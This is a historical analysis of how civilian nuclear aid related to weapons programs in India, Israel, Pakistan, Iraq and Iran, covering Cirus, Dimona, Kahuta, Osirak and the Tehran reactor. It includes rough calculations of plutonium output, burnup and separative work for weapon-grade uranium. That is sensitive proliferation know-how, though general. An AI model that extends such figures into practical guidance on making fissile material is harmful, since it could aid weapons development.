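The warnings did not prevent the test, perhaps because they carried little threat. State Department officials told the Canadians in 1972 that any punishment would depend on whether a test violated existing agreements, and India had already rejected their reading of those agreements. American intelligence analysts expected the possible loss of foreign aid to discourage a test but not to rule one out. The Nixon White House gave the subject low priority.

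### The explosion and the contract dispute

On 18 May 1974 India exploded the device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The designers had worked out the implosion themselves, and in 1972 they had built a small plutonium-fuelled reactor, Purnima, partly to study the behaviour of fast neutrons in plutonium. The Indian government announced a yield of about 12 kilotons, but foreign estimates were lower, often around 5. Jha's *'Smiling Buddha' was a near failure, claims US cable* reports that an American assessment from 1996 called the test a "near failure" without giving a reason. The National Security Archive suggested that the phrase referred to the low yield.

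India described the explosion as peaceful. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the day of the test, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) accepted that Indian leaders had not lied about their plans, because they had spoken of studies and had not said what would follow. But he assumed that the plutonium came from Cirus, and argued that if it did, India had broken the terms of the heavy-water sale as Washington had explained them in 1970. He acknowledged that the Indians disagreed.

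India had a case based on the wording of its 1956 agreement with Canada, which promised peaceful use without defining it. Canada could not narrow that promise on its own by sending a note fourteen years later. But India's defence depended on the explosion having a peaceful purpose, and in 1997 Ramanna told a news agency that the device had been a bomb. If he was right, India broke its promise to Canada even by its own definition of peaceful use. The American claim is weaker because the heavy-water contract did not mention plutonium.

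Officials also argued about whether the American heavy water was still in the reactor when it made the plutonium, because heavy water leaks and operators replace what is lost. Even if Cirus had lost a tenth of its heavy water every year after 1960, about a third of the original would have remained in 1970. In August 1974 the AEC's international security staff wanted to press India on the point but advised waiting until talks on assurances about Tarapur had finished.

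Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and its engineers worried about their other reactors. The Canadian-designed station in Rajasthan, which started up in 1972, was under inspection. Some Canadian inspectors still privately believed it had added to India's stock of weapon-grade plutonium, because they knew that operators had removed several fuel bundles early. This evidence is thin, since operators of new reactors of that type often remove some fuel early. The inspectors' colleagues feared that the design would get a reputation as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit".

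### What India could have done alone

By 1960 even the Canadians believed that India could complete Cirus without them, though they doubted it would run properly. Vasily Emelyanov, the Soviet official in charge of peaceful atomic energy, told Western negotiators that India could probably build a power station without their help, according to a record at the National Security Archive. His judgment may have suited Moscow, which had little reason to support strict Western conditions, but it agreed with India's argument that controls on equipment would achieve little.

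Later Indian projects allow a rough estimate of how much time foreign help saved. India's first heavy-water plant, at Nangal, opened in 1962 with a capacity of about 14 tonnes a year, so it could have filled Cirus around 1964 at the earliest. The American sale therefore saved perhaps four years, unless Norway or another producer had sold India the water instead. Indian engineers, who had already run Cirus for years, took roughly a decade to design and build Dhruva, a larger heavy-water reactor that first ran in 1985. If they had started from scratch in 1956 and taken ten to fourteen years, they would have finished a reactor between 1966 and 1970. India would then have had enough separated plutonium for a bomb between about 1968 and 1972, instead of by about 1965, as it did with foreign help.

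That is a delay of three to seven years, and India waited nine years after obtaining the plutonium to test a device. Perkovich's emphasis on politics suggests that the test might not have come much later. But the scientists used those nine years to design the device and gain experience with plutonium metal, and a late start would have delayed some of that work too. A test in the late 1970s seems a reasonable guess.

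This estimate excludes only Canadian and American help. A German company supplied the technology for Nangal, Britain supplied the fuel for Apsara, and France was India's first nuclear partner. Itty Abraham's *The Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb* (1998) treats such foreign help as part of the achievements that Indian leaders presented as home-grown. Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022) describes how India dealt with several suppliers so that no single one could control it. Without any foreign help, including training and published research, India would have taken far longer, but no later project offers a basis for calculating how much longer.

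A delay might also have changed the terms on which India obtained reactors. Cirus gave India uninspected plutonium before the NPT existed, and India could refuse to sign the treaty in 1968 without giving anything up. If India's own reactor had still been under construction at that point, any foreign supplier would have been more likely to demand inspection. India accepted inspection at Tarapur in 1963 because it wanted the plant and the United States insisted on it. Canada could have made the same demand over Cirus in 1956, but India might have gone to France, which was then helping Israel build a reactor in the Negev without international inspection.

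## Israel and Pakistan: what civilian help did and did not supply

India made its bomb material in a reactor it had received as civilian aid. The United States supplied research reactors to Israel and Pakistan, but Israel made its bomb material in a reactor from France, and Pakistan used centrifuges copied from European designs. Lavoy, writing for the Arms Control Association, nevertheless groups both countries with India as recipients that "did divert" American nuclear assistance to military uses. He does not name what Israel or Pakistan diverted, so the claim needs checking against what each country received.

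### Israel's first requests

Israel signed its agreement for cooperation on 12 July 1955, the second country to do so, after Turkey. According to the National Security Archive's *Before Dimona*, Prime Minister Moshe Sharett explained in his diary why he found no fault in the text. He correctly noted that it promised Israel a reactor and forbade only the misuse of that reactor, leaving Israel free to deal with other countries and to develop nuclear power by its own means.

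David Ben-Gurion, who returned to power that year, wanted to know whether Israel could build the basis for a weapons program. Ernst David Bergmann, the chemist who chaired Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, first tried to get it from the United States. At the Geneva conference in August 1955, he suggested surrounding a reactor's enriched core with natural uranium, some of which would turn into plutonium. The Israeli physicist Amos de-Shalit expected such a design to yield 8 grams a month. At that rate a significant quantity would take 83 years, so the plutonium would have been useful only for practising chemical separation. Strauss and other American officials told the Israelis that Atoms for Peace would not allow any plutonium production.

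In April 1956 an Israeli delegation told the Americans that Israel had decided to build a 10-megawatt reactor that used natural uranium and heavy water. The reactor would have made about 3 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran for 300 days. In July Bergmann asked Strauss for 10 tons of heavy water. The AEC replied in September that Israel would need a new agreement with stricter inspection, because the reactor could produce plutonium. Cohen and Burr (2015) report in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* that Israel then dropped the request.

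Weeks before Bergmann wrote, the AEC had approved more heavy water for India without a right of inspection. If it had treated Israel the same way, American heavy water might have gone into an uninspected Israeli reactor that made plutonium.

### The American reactor at Soreq

In 1957 Israel returned to the standard offer of a small pool reactor, and it signed the final contract with American Machine and Foundry (AMF) on 19 March 1958. The AEC paid its usual $350,000, and the reactor at Nahal Soreq first ran on 16 June 1960, according to JTA's *U.S. Government Presents Israel with $350,000 for Atomic Energy Reactor*. The news agency gave the reactor's power as 1 megawatt, while the AEC gave it as 5 megawatts in 1965. Two American scientists who visited in May 1961 found the operators restricted to five megawatt-hours a week, equal to one hour at 5 megawatts, because the containment system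 had been incomplete. They expected permission to run continuously at 5 megawatts soon.

The agreement allowed the United States to supply up to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. In 1964 the Israeli government planned to let the agreement lapse and buy its fuel through the IAEA. It changed its mind that December, kept the American supply and accepted IAEA inspection.

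The hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy touched on why Israel had hesitated. Congressman Melvin Price cited an Israeli press report that unfriendly IAEA members might embarrass Israel by proposing inspectors it would have to refuse. The agency's eleven inspectors at the time included a Pakistani, a Hungarian and a Soviet citizen. Smyth replied that the agency consulted countries informally so that none had to object in public.

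Israelis also trained in the United States, though the surviving news reports mention few of them. JTA's *Israel Scientist Accepted in U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's School* (1957) names Zeev Pelled as one of 50 foreigners admitted to a session at Argonne. JTA's *U.S. Invites Israel Scientists to Atoms for Peace Training* reports that American officials had told Israel about a four-week radioisotope course at Oak Ridge.

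Israel also trained people at home, at the Soreq reactor. Two American visitors, Staebler and Croach (1961), describe its early work in *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr*. Five people operated the reactor, and the Israelis planned to increase that to nine. The only equipment in regular use was a device for irradiating small samples, which researchers used to measure how much uranium was in ore. Israel was also recovering uranium from phosphate rock in a pilot plant near Rehovot, so the American reactor may have helped its search for a domestic supply.

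### The French reactor at Dimona

Shimon Peres, the director general of the defence ministry, thought Israel should buy as complete a package as possible from one foreign supplier. In September 1956, the same month the AEC replied to Bergmann, the French atomic energy commission agreed in principle to sell Israel a small research reactor. In late October Israel, France and Britain attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three. Cohen and Burr argue that the crisis strengthened France's resolve to build its own bomb and made it willing to help Israel build one too.

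In October 1957 Peres signed for a much larger reactor, similar in scale to the G-1 plutonium reactor at Marcoule in France. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the French company Saint-Gobain supplied the reprocessing plant for separating the plutonium under a separate deal. The company kept working after President Charles de Gaulle ended the government's official role in the project in 1960. A reprocessing plant is the clearest example of sensitive assistance, and very few people on either side knew about this one.

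France could not supply the heavy water, so Israel turned to Norway. Gunnar Randers, who directed Norway's atomic energy institute, knew what it was for. In August 1957 he wrote to the head of the trading company Noratom that Israel needed it for a 40-megawatt "production reactor". Noratom bought back 20 tons it had sold to Britain for the British weapons program, and the British shipped the water straight to Israel. The Norwegian foreign ministry insisted on a pledge of peaceful use and a right to inspect, which Israel accepted in February 1959. On paper, these terms were better than those the United States had obtained from India for almost the same amount.

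Their hosts told Staebler and Croach that they were the first foreign visitors to the site. The two reported a design power of 26 megawatts and a core of about 6 tons of natural uranium. Over 300 days at full power, such a reactor would make 7 to 8 kilograms of plutonium, about one significant quantity. They also thought the Israelis could later double the power with some modifications.

### How Washington missed it

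The United States had several early clues. In April 1958 Bergmann told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Intelligence officials assumed he meant the one at Soreq, where construction had begun in January. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an AEC representative about the sale of heavy water, but his account never got past the middle levels of the State Department and the AEC.

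The first explicit report came in the summer of 1960 from an employee of AMF, the company that had built Soreq. He told the American embassy he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that French workers were building a power reactor near Beersheba. That September, embassy staff on a helicopter tour asked about a large construction site in the Negev. Their host, the Israeli treasury official Addy Cohen, told them it was a textile plant, an answer he later said he had made up on the spot.

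In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, visited Israel to advise on nuclear education. He concluded that the Israelis were training far more people than their declared program required. At the Weizmann Institute someone let slip that one laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg took his suspicions to American officials as soon as he left.

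An American intelligence committee reported on 2 December 1960 that Israel's nuclear project included a plutonium separation plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) calls this the only known American report to say so unequivocally, and later estimates treated the question as open until the late 1960s. On 16 December the French foreign minister admitted his country's role to Secretary of State Christian Herter. Five days later, Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was exclusively for peaceful purposes.

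Cohen and Burr argue that Dimona might not have survived if Washington had discovered it a year or two earlier and pressed France and Norway. Pressure on Norway could plausibly have worked, because its diplomats feared exposure and the reactor could not run without heavy water. Pressure on France might have achieved less because the French were building their own bomb, although de Gaulle did withdraw official support in 1960.

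The documents also show that CIA director Allen Dulles told Eisenhower on 19 December that Israel was creating confusion by associating the large reactor with the small American one at Soreq. Cohen and Burr go further, writing that by 1958 Israel's plan was to use the American package as camouflage. Israel's earlier requests suggest that Soreq took on this role later, because Bergmann had wanted a plutonium-producing reactor from the United States and accepted the pool reactor only after the AEC insisted on inspection.

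The civilian program also helped expose Dimona, because the AMF employee and Gomberg were both in Israel for civilian nuclear work. Ambassador Ogden Reid suggested using a routine inspection at Soreq as an occasion to ask for a visit to the new reactor.

### Eight visits to Dimona

American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, mostly because President John F. Kennedy pressed Israel in 1963 to accept regular visits. In 1961 the site's director, Emanuel Pratt, told Staebler and Croach about plans for a pilot plant that would separate plutonium from one kilogram of used fuel a day. The visitors worked out that this plant could not keep up with the reactor:

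26 megawatts × 365 days ÷ 0.365 tons of fuel ≈ 26,000 megawatt-days per ton

Operators replace natural-uranium fuel after it has given off far less heat than that. Fuel irradiated briefly enough to make weapon-grade plutonium contains about one gram of plutonium per kilogram. The declared plant would therefore have separated only about a third of a kilogram a year.

The real plant went six storeys underground. Cohen and Burr write in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (2025) that Israel finished it by 1965, began producing weapon-grade plutonium in 1966 and reprocessed the core every six months. With the reactor at 26 megawatts, six months would give a burnup of about 780 megawatt-days per ton, close to that of Cirus when its operators changed the core just as often.

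The 1966 visitors conceded a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit. The April 1967 team reported flatly that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. About a month later, on the eve of the June war, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

| Israel | American reactor at Soreq | Reactor at Dimona |
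| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor | Pool type, up to 5 MW, from AMF | Heavy-water type, 26 MW declared, from France |
| Fuel and other material | American enriched uranium, up to 10 kg uranium-235 | Natural uranium, at first from France, and 20 tons of Norwegian heavy water |
| Training | Courses in the United States and work at Soreq | French nuclear centres and French staff on site |
| Safeguards | American inspection, later IAEA | Pledges to France and Norway, and managed American visits |
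| Source of bomb material | None known | Plutonium, separated at Dimona from 1966 |

### Pakistan's research reactor

Pakistan had no nuclear program before Atoms for Peace. Its government set up an Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1950s, after Eisenhower's speech, and the commission wanted a larger reactor than Turkey's. The United States offered a copy of a heavy-water research reactor at Argonne for about $1 million, but Pakistan did not find the money. The commission then asked about a copy of Canada's NRX, the model for Cirus, at about $7 million. According to Mansoor Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022), the government's planners chose to pay for a hydroelectric dam instead.

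In 1959 Pakistan's atomic energy commission settled for a pool reactor with a budget of $600,000. AMF built the reactor, known as PARR-1, at Nilore, near Islamabad, and it first ran in December 1965. It had a power of 5 megawatts, the same as Israel's Soreq reactor, and used highly enriched uranium from the United States. Pakistan received American material through an IAEA project, so the agency's safeguards applied from the beginning.

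Like other reactors fuelled with highly enriched uranium, PARR-1 made very little plutonium, and its fuel was the greater risk. Pakistani engineers switched the reactor to low-enriched uranium in 1991 and raised its power to 10 megawatts, but the old fuel stayed in the country under IAEA inspection. The United States tried to recover it in 2009 and failed.

### Training and the Karachi power station

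Pakistan gained more from training than from the reactor. Ishrat Usmani, who led the Atomic Energy Commission from 1960, sent several hundred young scientists and engineers to laboratories and universities in the United States, Canada and Europe. Many returned to work at the institute at Nilore, which opened a reactor school in 1967. Munir Ahmad Khan, who trained at Argonne under Atoms for Peace, worked at the IAEA from 1958 until he succeeded Usmani in 1972.

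Canada provided the only large reactor of that period, a 137-megawatt station at Karachi built by Canadian General Electric, which started up in 1971. It ran on natural uranium and heavy water and produced about 430 megawatts of heat, more than ten times as much as Cirus. Power-station fuel yields roughly half a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so at half its capacity the station would make about 40 kilograms a year. That is five significant quantities, though of a grade less suited to bombs.

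The IAEA inspected the Karachi station, but inspections came under strain after Canada cut off fuel and spare parts in 1976 and Pakistan learned to make its own fuel. In 1981 the agency's director general told its board that he could no longer be sure of detecting a diversion there. Pakistan later accepted more monitoring equipment. No public evidence shows that anyone removed fuel for weapons.

Pakistan also tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and it built a small uninspected one, New Labs, next to PARR-1. For most of the 1980s and 1990s, New Labs had no uninspected fuel to process. That changed only in 1998, when Pakistan started up its own heavy-water reactor at Khushab. Pakistan could have had plutonium many years earlier if it had been willing to break the safeguards at Karachi.

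### Centrifuges from Europe

Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the 1971 war with India. In January 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the new president, gathered the country's scientists at Multan and asked them to build a nuclear bomb. India's 1974 nuclear test made the work more urgent.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, worked in Amsterdam for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He translated technical documents and had access to centrifuge designs, and at the end of 1975 he went home with drawings and the names of suppliers. Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and bought many of its parts from European companies.

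The early machines were weak, but a country could build them in large numbers. Making 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 units of separative work if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A machine of the first type did about 2 units a year, so 2,700 of them could make that amount annually. Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, and most accounts agree that Pakistan used it in the tests of May 1998. American laboratories reportedly disagreed about whether the last test also involved plutonium.

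Pakistan's civilian program supplied much of the rest. The Atomic Energy Commission under Munir Khan mined the uranium, converted it to gas, designed an implosion device and prepared the test site. Bashiruddin Mahmood, an engineer who had worked at the Karachi station, ran the enrichment project before A. Q. Khan took it over in 1976.

| Pakistan | PARR-1 | Karachi | Kahuta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
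| Reactor or plant | American pool reactor, 5 MW, 1965 | Canadian power station, 137 MW of electricity, 1971 | Centrifuge plant from European designs |
| Fuel or feed | American HEU | Natural uranium, Canadian and later Pakistani | Natural uranium |
| Training | American, Canadian and European laboratories | Canada | A. Q. Khan's job in the Netherlands |
| Safeguards | IAEA | IAEA | None |
| Source of bomb material | None known | None known | HEU |

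### Did they divert American assistance?

Diverting assistance normally means turning something supplied for peaceful use to military ends. India's use of American heavy water in Cirus was diversion in this sense if the 1974 explosion was military. The records of Soreq and PARR-1 show no diversion, since inspectors reported no missing fuel and neither reactor made a useful amount of plutonium. Israel did divert heavy water, but that water came from Norway, and using it for weapons broke the pledge of February 1959.

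American funding is harder to establish. In December 1960 Herter and AEC chairman John McCone told Eisenhower that Israel had paid for Dimona with American aid, while a Treasury official suspected that the money came from tax-deductible donations to charities. The French foreign minister also assumed that the money came from the United States. None of them could trace the money, and their estimates of the cost ranged from about $40 million to $200 million. Even if they were right, Washington had not given the money as nuclear assistance.

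Another suspicion concerns HEU that went missing from NUMEC, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. According to the History News Network's *Was U.S. Highly Enriched Uranium Diverted to Israel's Nuclear Weapons Program?*, senior American officials in the 1960s believed that American citizens were helping Israel's weapons program. Nobody has proved that the uranium reached Israel. If it did, it was stolen from an American factory, not supplied under the agreement for cooperation.

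Lavoy's claim holds only if assistance includes what people learned. By that standard Pakistan is the stronger case, because the commission that designed its bomb developed with American, Canadian and European training. But a recipient's promises under an agreement for cooperation covered materials, equipment and restricted information, and did not restrict what trained engineers worked on for the rest of their lives. Lavoy is more persuasive when he writes that the United States stimulated interest in nuclear research in countries that had no program, including Pakistan. The scientists Bhutto asked for a bomb in 1972 came from a community that Pakistan had been sending abroad for more than a decade.

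## Iraq and Iran: reactors supplied under safeguards

Iraq and Iran joined the NPT and had to accept full-scope safeguards, unlike Israel and Pakistan, which stayed out and could lawfully run plants that inspectors never saw. Iraq and Iran nevertheless did secret work that inspectors missed for years, and foreign aircraft bombed sites in both countries that the IAEA had been inspecting.

### Iraq's suppliers and their need for oil

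The Soviet Union supplied several friendly governments, including Iraq's, with their first reactors. The Iraqi reactor started up in the late 1960s at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, with an output of 2 megawatts. Iraq later raised the output to 5 megawatts and ran the reactor on uranium enriched to 80%.

Iraqi leaders began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because they feared an Israeli arsenal, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Around the end of 1974 they asked France for a graphite-moderated reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Osiris, a 70-megawatt pool reactor for testing materials, with a small companion reactor. The French called the project Osirak, from Osiris and Iraq. That September Saddam Hussein,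 then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

France had strong reasons to sell reactors, because oil prices had soared and it imported nearly all its oil. According to *Oil for Atoms* (2022), the crisis pushed the French government to build reactors at home and sell them in the Persian Gulf. MERIP's *Little Satan Stuck in Arms Export Trap* (1987) says the first big contracts with Baghdad, which Prime Minister Jacques Chirac signed in 1974, looked like a clever answer to the price rises. By July 1980 Iraq was France's second-largest oil supplier and had bought more than $1.5 billion of French arms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi-French nuclear deal worries Israel*.

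France's contract with Iraq promised uranium enriched to 93%, but in the late 1970s French engineers developed Caramel, a fuel enriched to about 7% and useless for bombs. According to Time's *The Iraqi Bombshell*, Iraq threatened to cancel its oil contracts when France tried to substitute Caramel. France gave way, partly because Caramel was not yet on the market, and in June 1980 delivered about 12 kilograms of HEU, roughly half a significant quantity.

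Italy, another large buyer of Iraqi oil, sold Iraq laboratories. In March 1980, Italian officials said the two supplied under a 1978 deal could not produce or extract plutonium, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Italy denies report of Iraq A-weapons deal* (1980). American officials who saw details of the program disagreed. Pickering and Vest wrote in *Proposed Demarche On Italy-Iraq Nuclear Cooperation* (1980) that the laboratories would let Iraqis practise every basic step of reprocessing and that Italy was training Iraqi specialists in it. Both could be right if the laboratories were too small to produce plutonium but good enough to teach the method.

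Washington also asked Italy not to sell Iraq a natural-uranium reactor called Cirene. Had Iraq left the NPT, it could have kept such a reactor running without foreign enriched fuel. If the Italians feared an Iraqi oil embargo, the American ambassador could promise to help them find other supplies.

### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

A reactor like Osirak makes almost no plutonium in its own fuel, so Iraq would have had to put natural or depleted uranium in and around the core. Estimates of the yield differ by a factor of 25:

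| Source of estimate | Plutonium a year | Time for 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA, 1983, without extra uranium around the core | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, 1983, with uranium around the core | up to 10 kg | 10 months |
| IAEA safeguards department, best arrangement | 8–16 kg | 6–12 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the Israeli strike | 25 kg | 4 months |

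Much of the difference between the estimates comes from different assumptions about how far Iraq could rebuild the core. Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms is too high. To make that much plutonium in a year, the reactor would have had to run at 70 megawatts every day and produce as much plutonium per megawatt-day as a natural-uranium reactor. Reiter says that equipment attached to the reactor would have limited it to 40 megawatts.

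Fuel supply limited Iraq's potential plutonium production more than reactor power did. Each megawatt-day uses up about 1.25 grams of uranium-235, including nuclei that absorb a neutron without splitting. The French delivery contained about 11.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and operators usually replace research-reactor fuel when about half of its uranium-235 is gone. The delivery would therefore have lasted about 4,600 megawatt-days, or less than four months at 40 megawatts. Even at one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, Iraq would have made less than 5 kilograms before needing more fuel from France.

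Hans Gruemm, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department, defended the agency in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He argued that making a significant quantity of plutonium would take several cores a year, which France and the agency would notice. The uranium around the core would also be visible from the edge of the pool. The IAEA planned to install cameras and, once more highly enriched uranium arrived, to visit every two weeks. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reports that a secret agreement would have kept French staff at the site until 1989. Reiter cites an estimate that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times.

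Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told Congress after the Israeli strike that Iraq could have evaded the agency. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months after an Iranian air raid in September 1980. Two inspectors got in the following January and found all the fuel, working at night and using flashlights in rooms without blackout curtains. Richter's critics noted that he had never inspected Iraq. Gruemm and the French thought Iraq would find it hard to surround the core with uranium undetected. Each had a sale or a reputation to protect, but the CIA did not, and it reached the same view in 1983.

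The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman raised a more serious objection, which Gruemm quoted. He said safeguards were good and reasonable while a country respected them, but that any member could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Gruemm conceded that detection deters only if punishment follows, and he doubted that the Security Council was as reliable as his inspectors. He also asked why Israel did not open Dimona to inspection if it thought inspection inadequate.

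### The 1981 strike

Before turning to an air strike, Israel pressed France to cancel the sale, and in April 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment on the French Mediterranean coast. Scientists working for Iraq were murdered, and most accounts blame Israel. In October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an air strike to his security cabinet. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence both had doubts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, but Begin prevailed.

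On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before it had run. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The IAEA's board and the Security Council condemned it, and the council also called on Israel to accept safeguards. The United States delayed F-16 deliveries to Israel for a few months. In November IAEA inspectors accounted for all 39 French fuel assemblies.

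Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an introduction by the National Security Archive, says France had told Washington about secret measures to keep Iraq from misusing the reactor or the fuel. One was to irradiate the highly enriched uranium in advance, which made it harder to handle. The documents do not show whether Israel knew about these measures.

### Whether the strike slowed Iraq down

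Reiter argues that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor did not set back Iraq's weapons program. He reports that Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, from detention in September 1981 and told him to build a weapon in secret. Over a decade, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Much of that growth came late in the decade, so the strike cannot explain all of it.

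Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he told Saddam. At that time IAEA inspectors checked the material and sites a government had declared. They kept verifying the French fuel at Tuwaitha while Iraq built enrichment equipment elsewhere, including in another part of the same complex.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program but also pushed it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, after a decade of gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one weapon by 1993 or 1994.

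Reiter, by contrast, writes that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. His source is the physicist Khidhir Hamza, whom several colleagues and inspectors accused of exaggerating. But other records show Saddam telling aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed the bomb. Both accounts can be largely right if Saddam wanted a weapon before 1981 but had not organised anyone to make it. Braut-Hegghammer's interviews describe the effort before the strike as directionless and disorganised.

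Tamsett's best argument is that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because it had been forced to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium. That would follow only if Osirak had given Iraq a practical way to make plutonium for a bomb, which the fuel supply and French staff make doubtful. Still, nobody can show that Saddam would have been content with an inspected reactor for ten years. He might have started a secret enrichment program anyway, perhaps later.

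### The 1990 plan to use inspected fuel

The HEU was a more immediate danger than the plutonium. The CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs and Options*, a memorandum from about 1979, estimated that Iraq could turn the French fuel into a bomb by 1983 or 1984, or possibly as early as 1981. It added that Iraq would have to break its safeguards openly to do so, and would do this only as a last resort.

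In August 1990, Iraq invaded Kuwait and faced war with an American-led coalition. As a last resort, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the arms industry, ordered a crash program to extract the uranium from the research-reactor fuel. Iraq had about 12 kilograms of French HEU and about 14 kilograms of fresh Soviet fuel, which together held roughly 23 kilograms of uranium-235. The used Soviet fuel would have brought the total above a significant quantity. Engineers built a chemical line at Tuwaitha and planned to enrich some of the Soviet material further in a small group of centrifuges. They hoped to have a weapon by about April 1991.

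IAEA inspectors verified the fuel in November 1990 and, at their usual two visits a year, would not have returned until the following spring. Iraq could have started dissolving the fuel just after they left. But the coalition's bombing began in January 1991 and damaged Tuwaitha before chemists had dissolved any. The bomb design was also unfinished. Inspectors did not learn of the plan until 1995, when Kamel defected and Iraqi officials disclosed it. By then the IAEA had removed all the HEU from the country.

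Supporters of the 1981 strike could cite this episode. If France had kept sending HEU, a working Osirak might have left several more cores of French fuel in Iraq by 1990, just after the French staff were due to leave. But after the attack France insisted on Caramel fuel for any rebuilt reactor, and it might have required Caramel even without the attack once the fuel was available.

### Iran and the United States to 1979

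Iran signed its agreement for cooperation with the United States in March 1957. Jonah Glick-Unterman, in *Atomizing Iran*, finds that American officials mainly wanted to tie the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, to the West. He finds no sign in the State Department archives that guilt over the 1953 coup played a part. He also suggests that Eisenhower may have foreseen and accepted the spread of weapons, but his evidence is thin, since it relies on a sentence about the vulnerability of American industry that drafters cut from the 1953 speech.

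The Tehran Research Reactor started up in November 1967, though Glick-Unterman dates it to 1959. It is a 5-megawatt pool reactor from American Machine and Foundry, which also built the Israeli and Pakistani research reactors. The United States supplied about 5.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, roughly a fifth of a significant quantity. Like the Soreq reactor, which had the same power, it could make very little plutonium.

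The shah's nuclear ambitions grew with the price of oil. In January 1974, according to *Oil for Atoms*, he offered France petroleum in exchange for reactors. Later that year he founded an atomic energy organisation and set a target of 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power in about twenty years. The West German firm Kraftwerk Union began building two large reactors at Bushehr on the Gulf coast in 1975. Iran also lent France $1 billion for the Eurodif enrichment plant, took a share in it, and arranged to buy two French reactors. It planned to buy up to eight from American companies.

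Iran needed engineers for its nuclear program. In 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to train a few dozen Iranians in a special master's program in nuclear engineering, at Iran's expense. MIT students voted heavily against the program, but the faculty let it proceed. Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned his doctorate in the same department in 1977, later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation and negotiated the technical part of the 2015 nuclear agreement.

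American officials worried most about the plutonium. A 1,000-megawatt power reactor makes more than 200 kilograms a year, so the shah's full program would have made about 5,000 kilograms a year, or more than 600 significant quantities. In June 1974 a French journalist asked the shah whether Iran would have nuclear weapons, and he was quoted as answering "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". His government denied that he had said this.

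President Gerald Ford's administration tried to sell reactors to Iran while limiting the country's control over the used fuel. Its negotiating position, set in April 1975 by National Security Decision Memorandum 292, allowed Iran to make fuel from American uranium but required American consent to reprocess that fuel. Washington would be more willing to consent if Iran built a multinational plant with the supplier of the technology as an active partner. The Iranians objected that a treaty member should not need another country's permission. In April 1976 Ford softened the position, keeping the multinational idea and seeking ways to buy back or exchange the used fuel.

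Negotiators under President Jimmy Carter initialled an agreement in July 1978 that kept the American right of consent. The shah fell the following February, before the agreement took effect. The United States never delivered a power reactor or a reprocessing plant to Iran.

### From Argentine fuel to 20% enrichment

After the revolution the United States refused to supply more fuel for the Tehran reactor, including fuel Iran had paid for. Iran turned to Argentina, whose state company INVAP redesigned the core for uranium enriched to just under 20% and delivered about 116 kilograms of it in 1993. The change removed highly enriched uranium from the reactor's fuel supply, as the American conversion program was doing at other reactors.

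Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists also secretly used the reactor to irradiate about 7 kilograms of undeclared uranium, from which they separated far less than a gram of plutonium. Iran admitted this to the IAEA in 2003.

By 2009 the Argentine fuel for the Tehran reactor was running out, and Iran asked the IAEA for help in buying more. The United States, France and Russia proposed that Iran send out 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, which Russia and France would make into fuel. The talks broke down over when and where to make the exchange. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself, saying the fuel was for the Tehran reactor.

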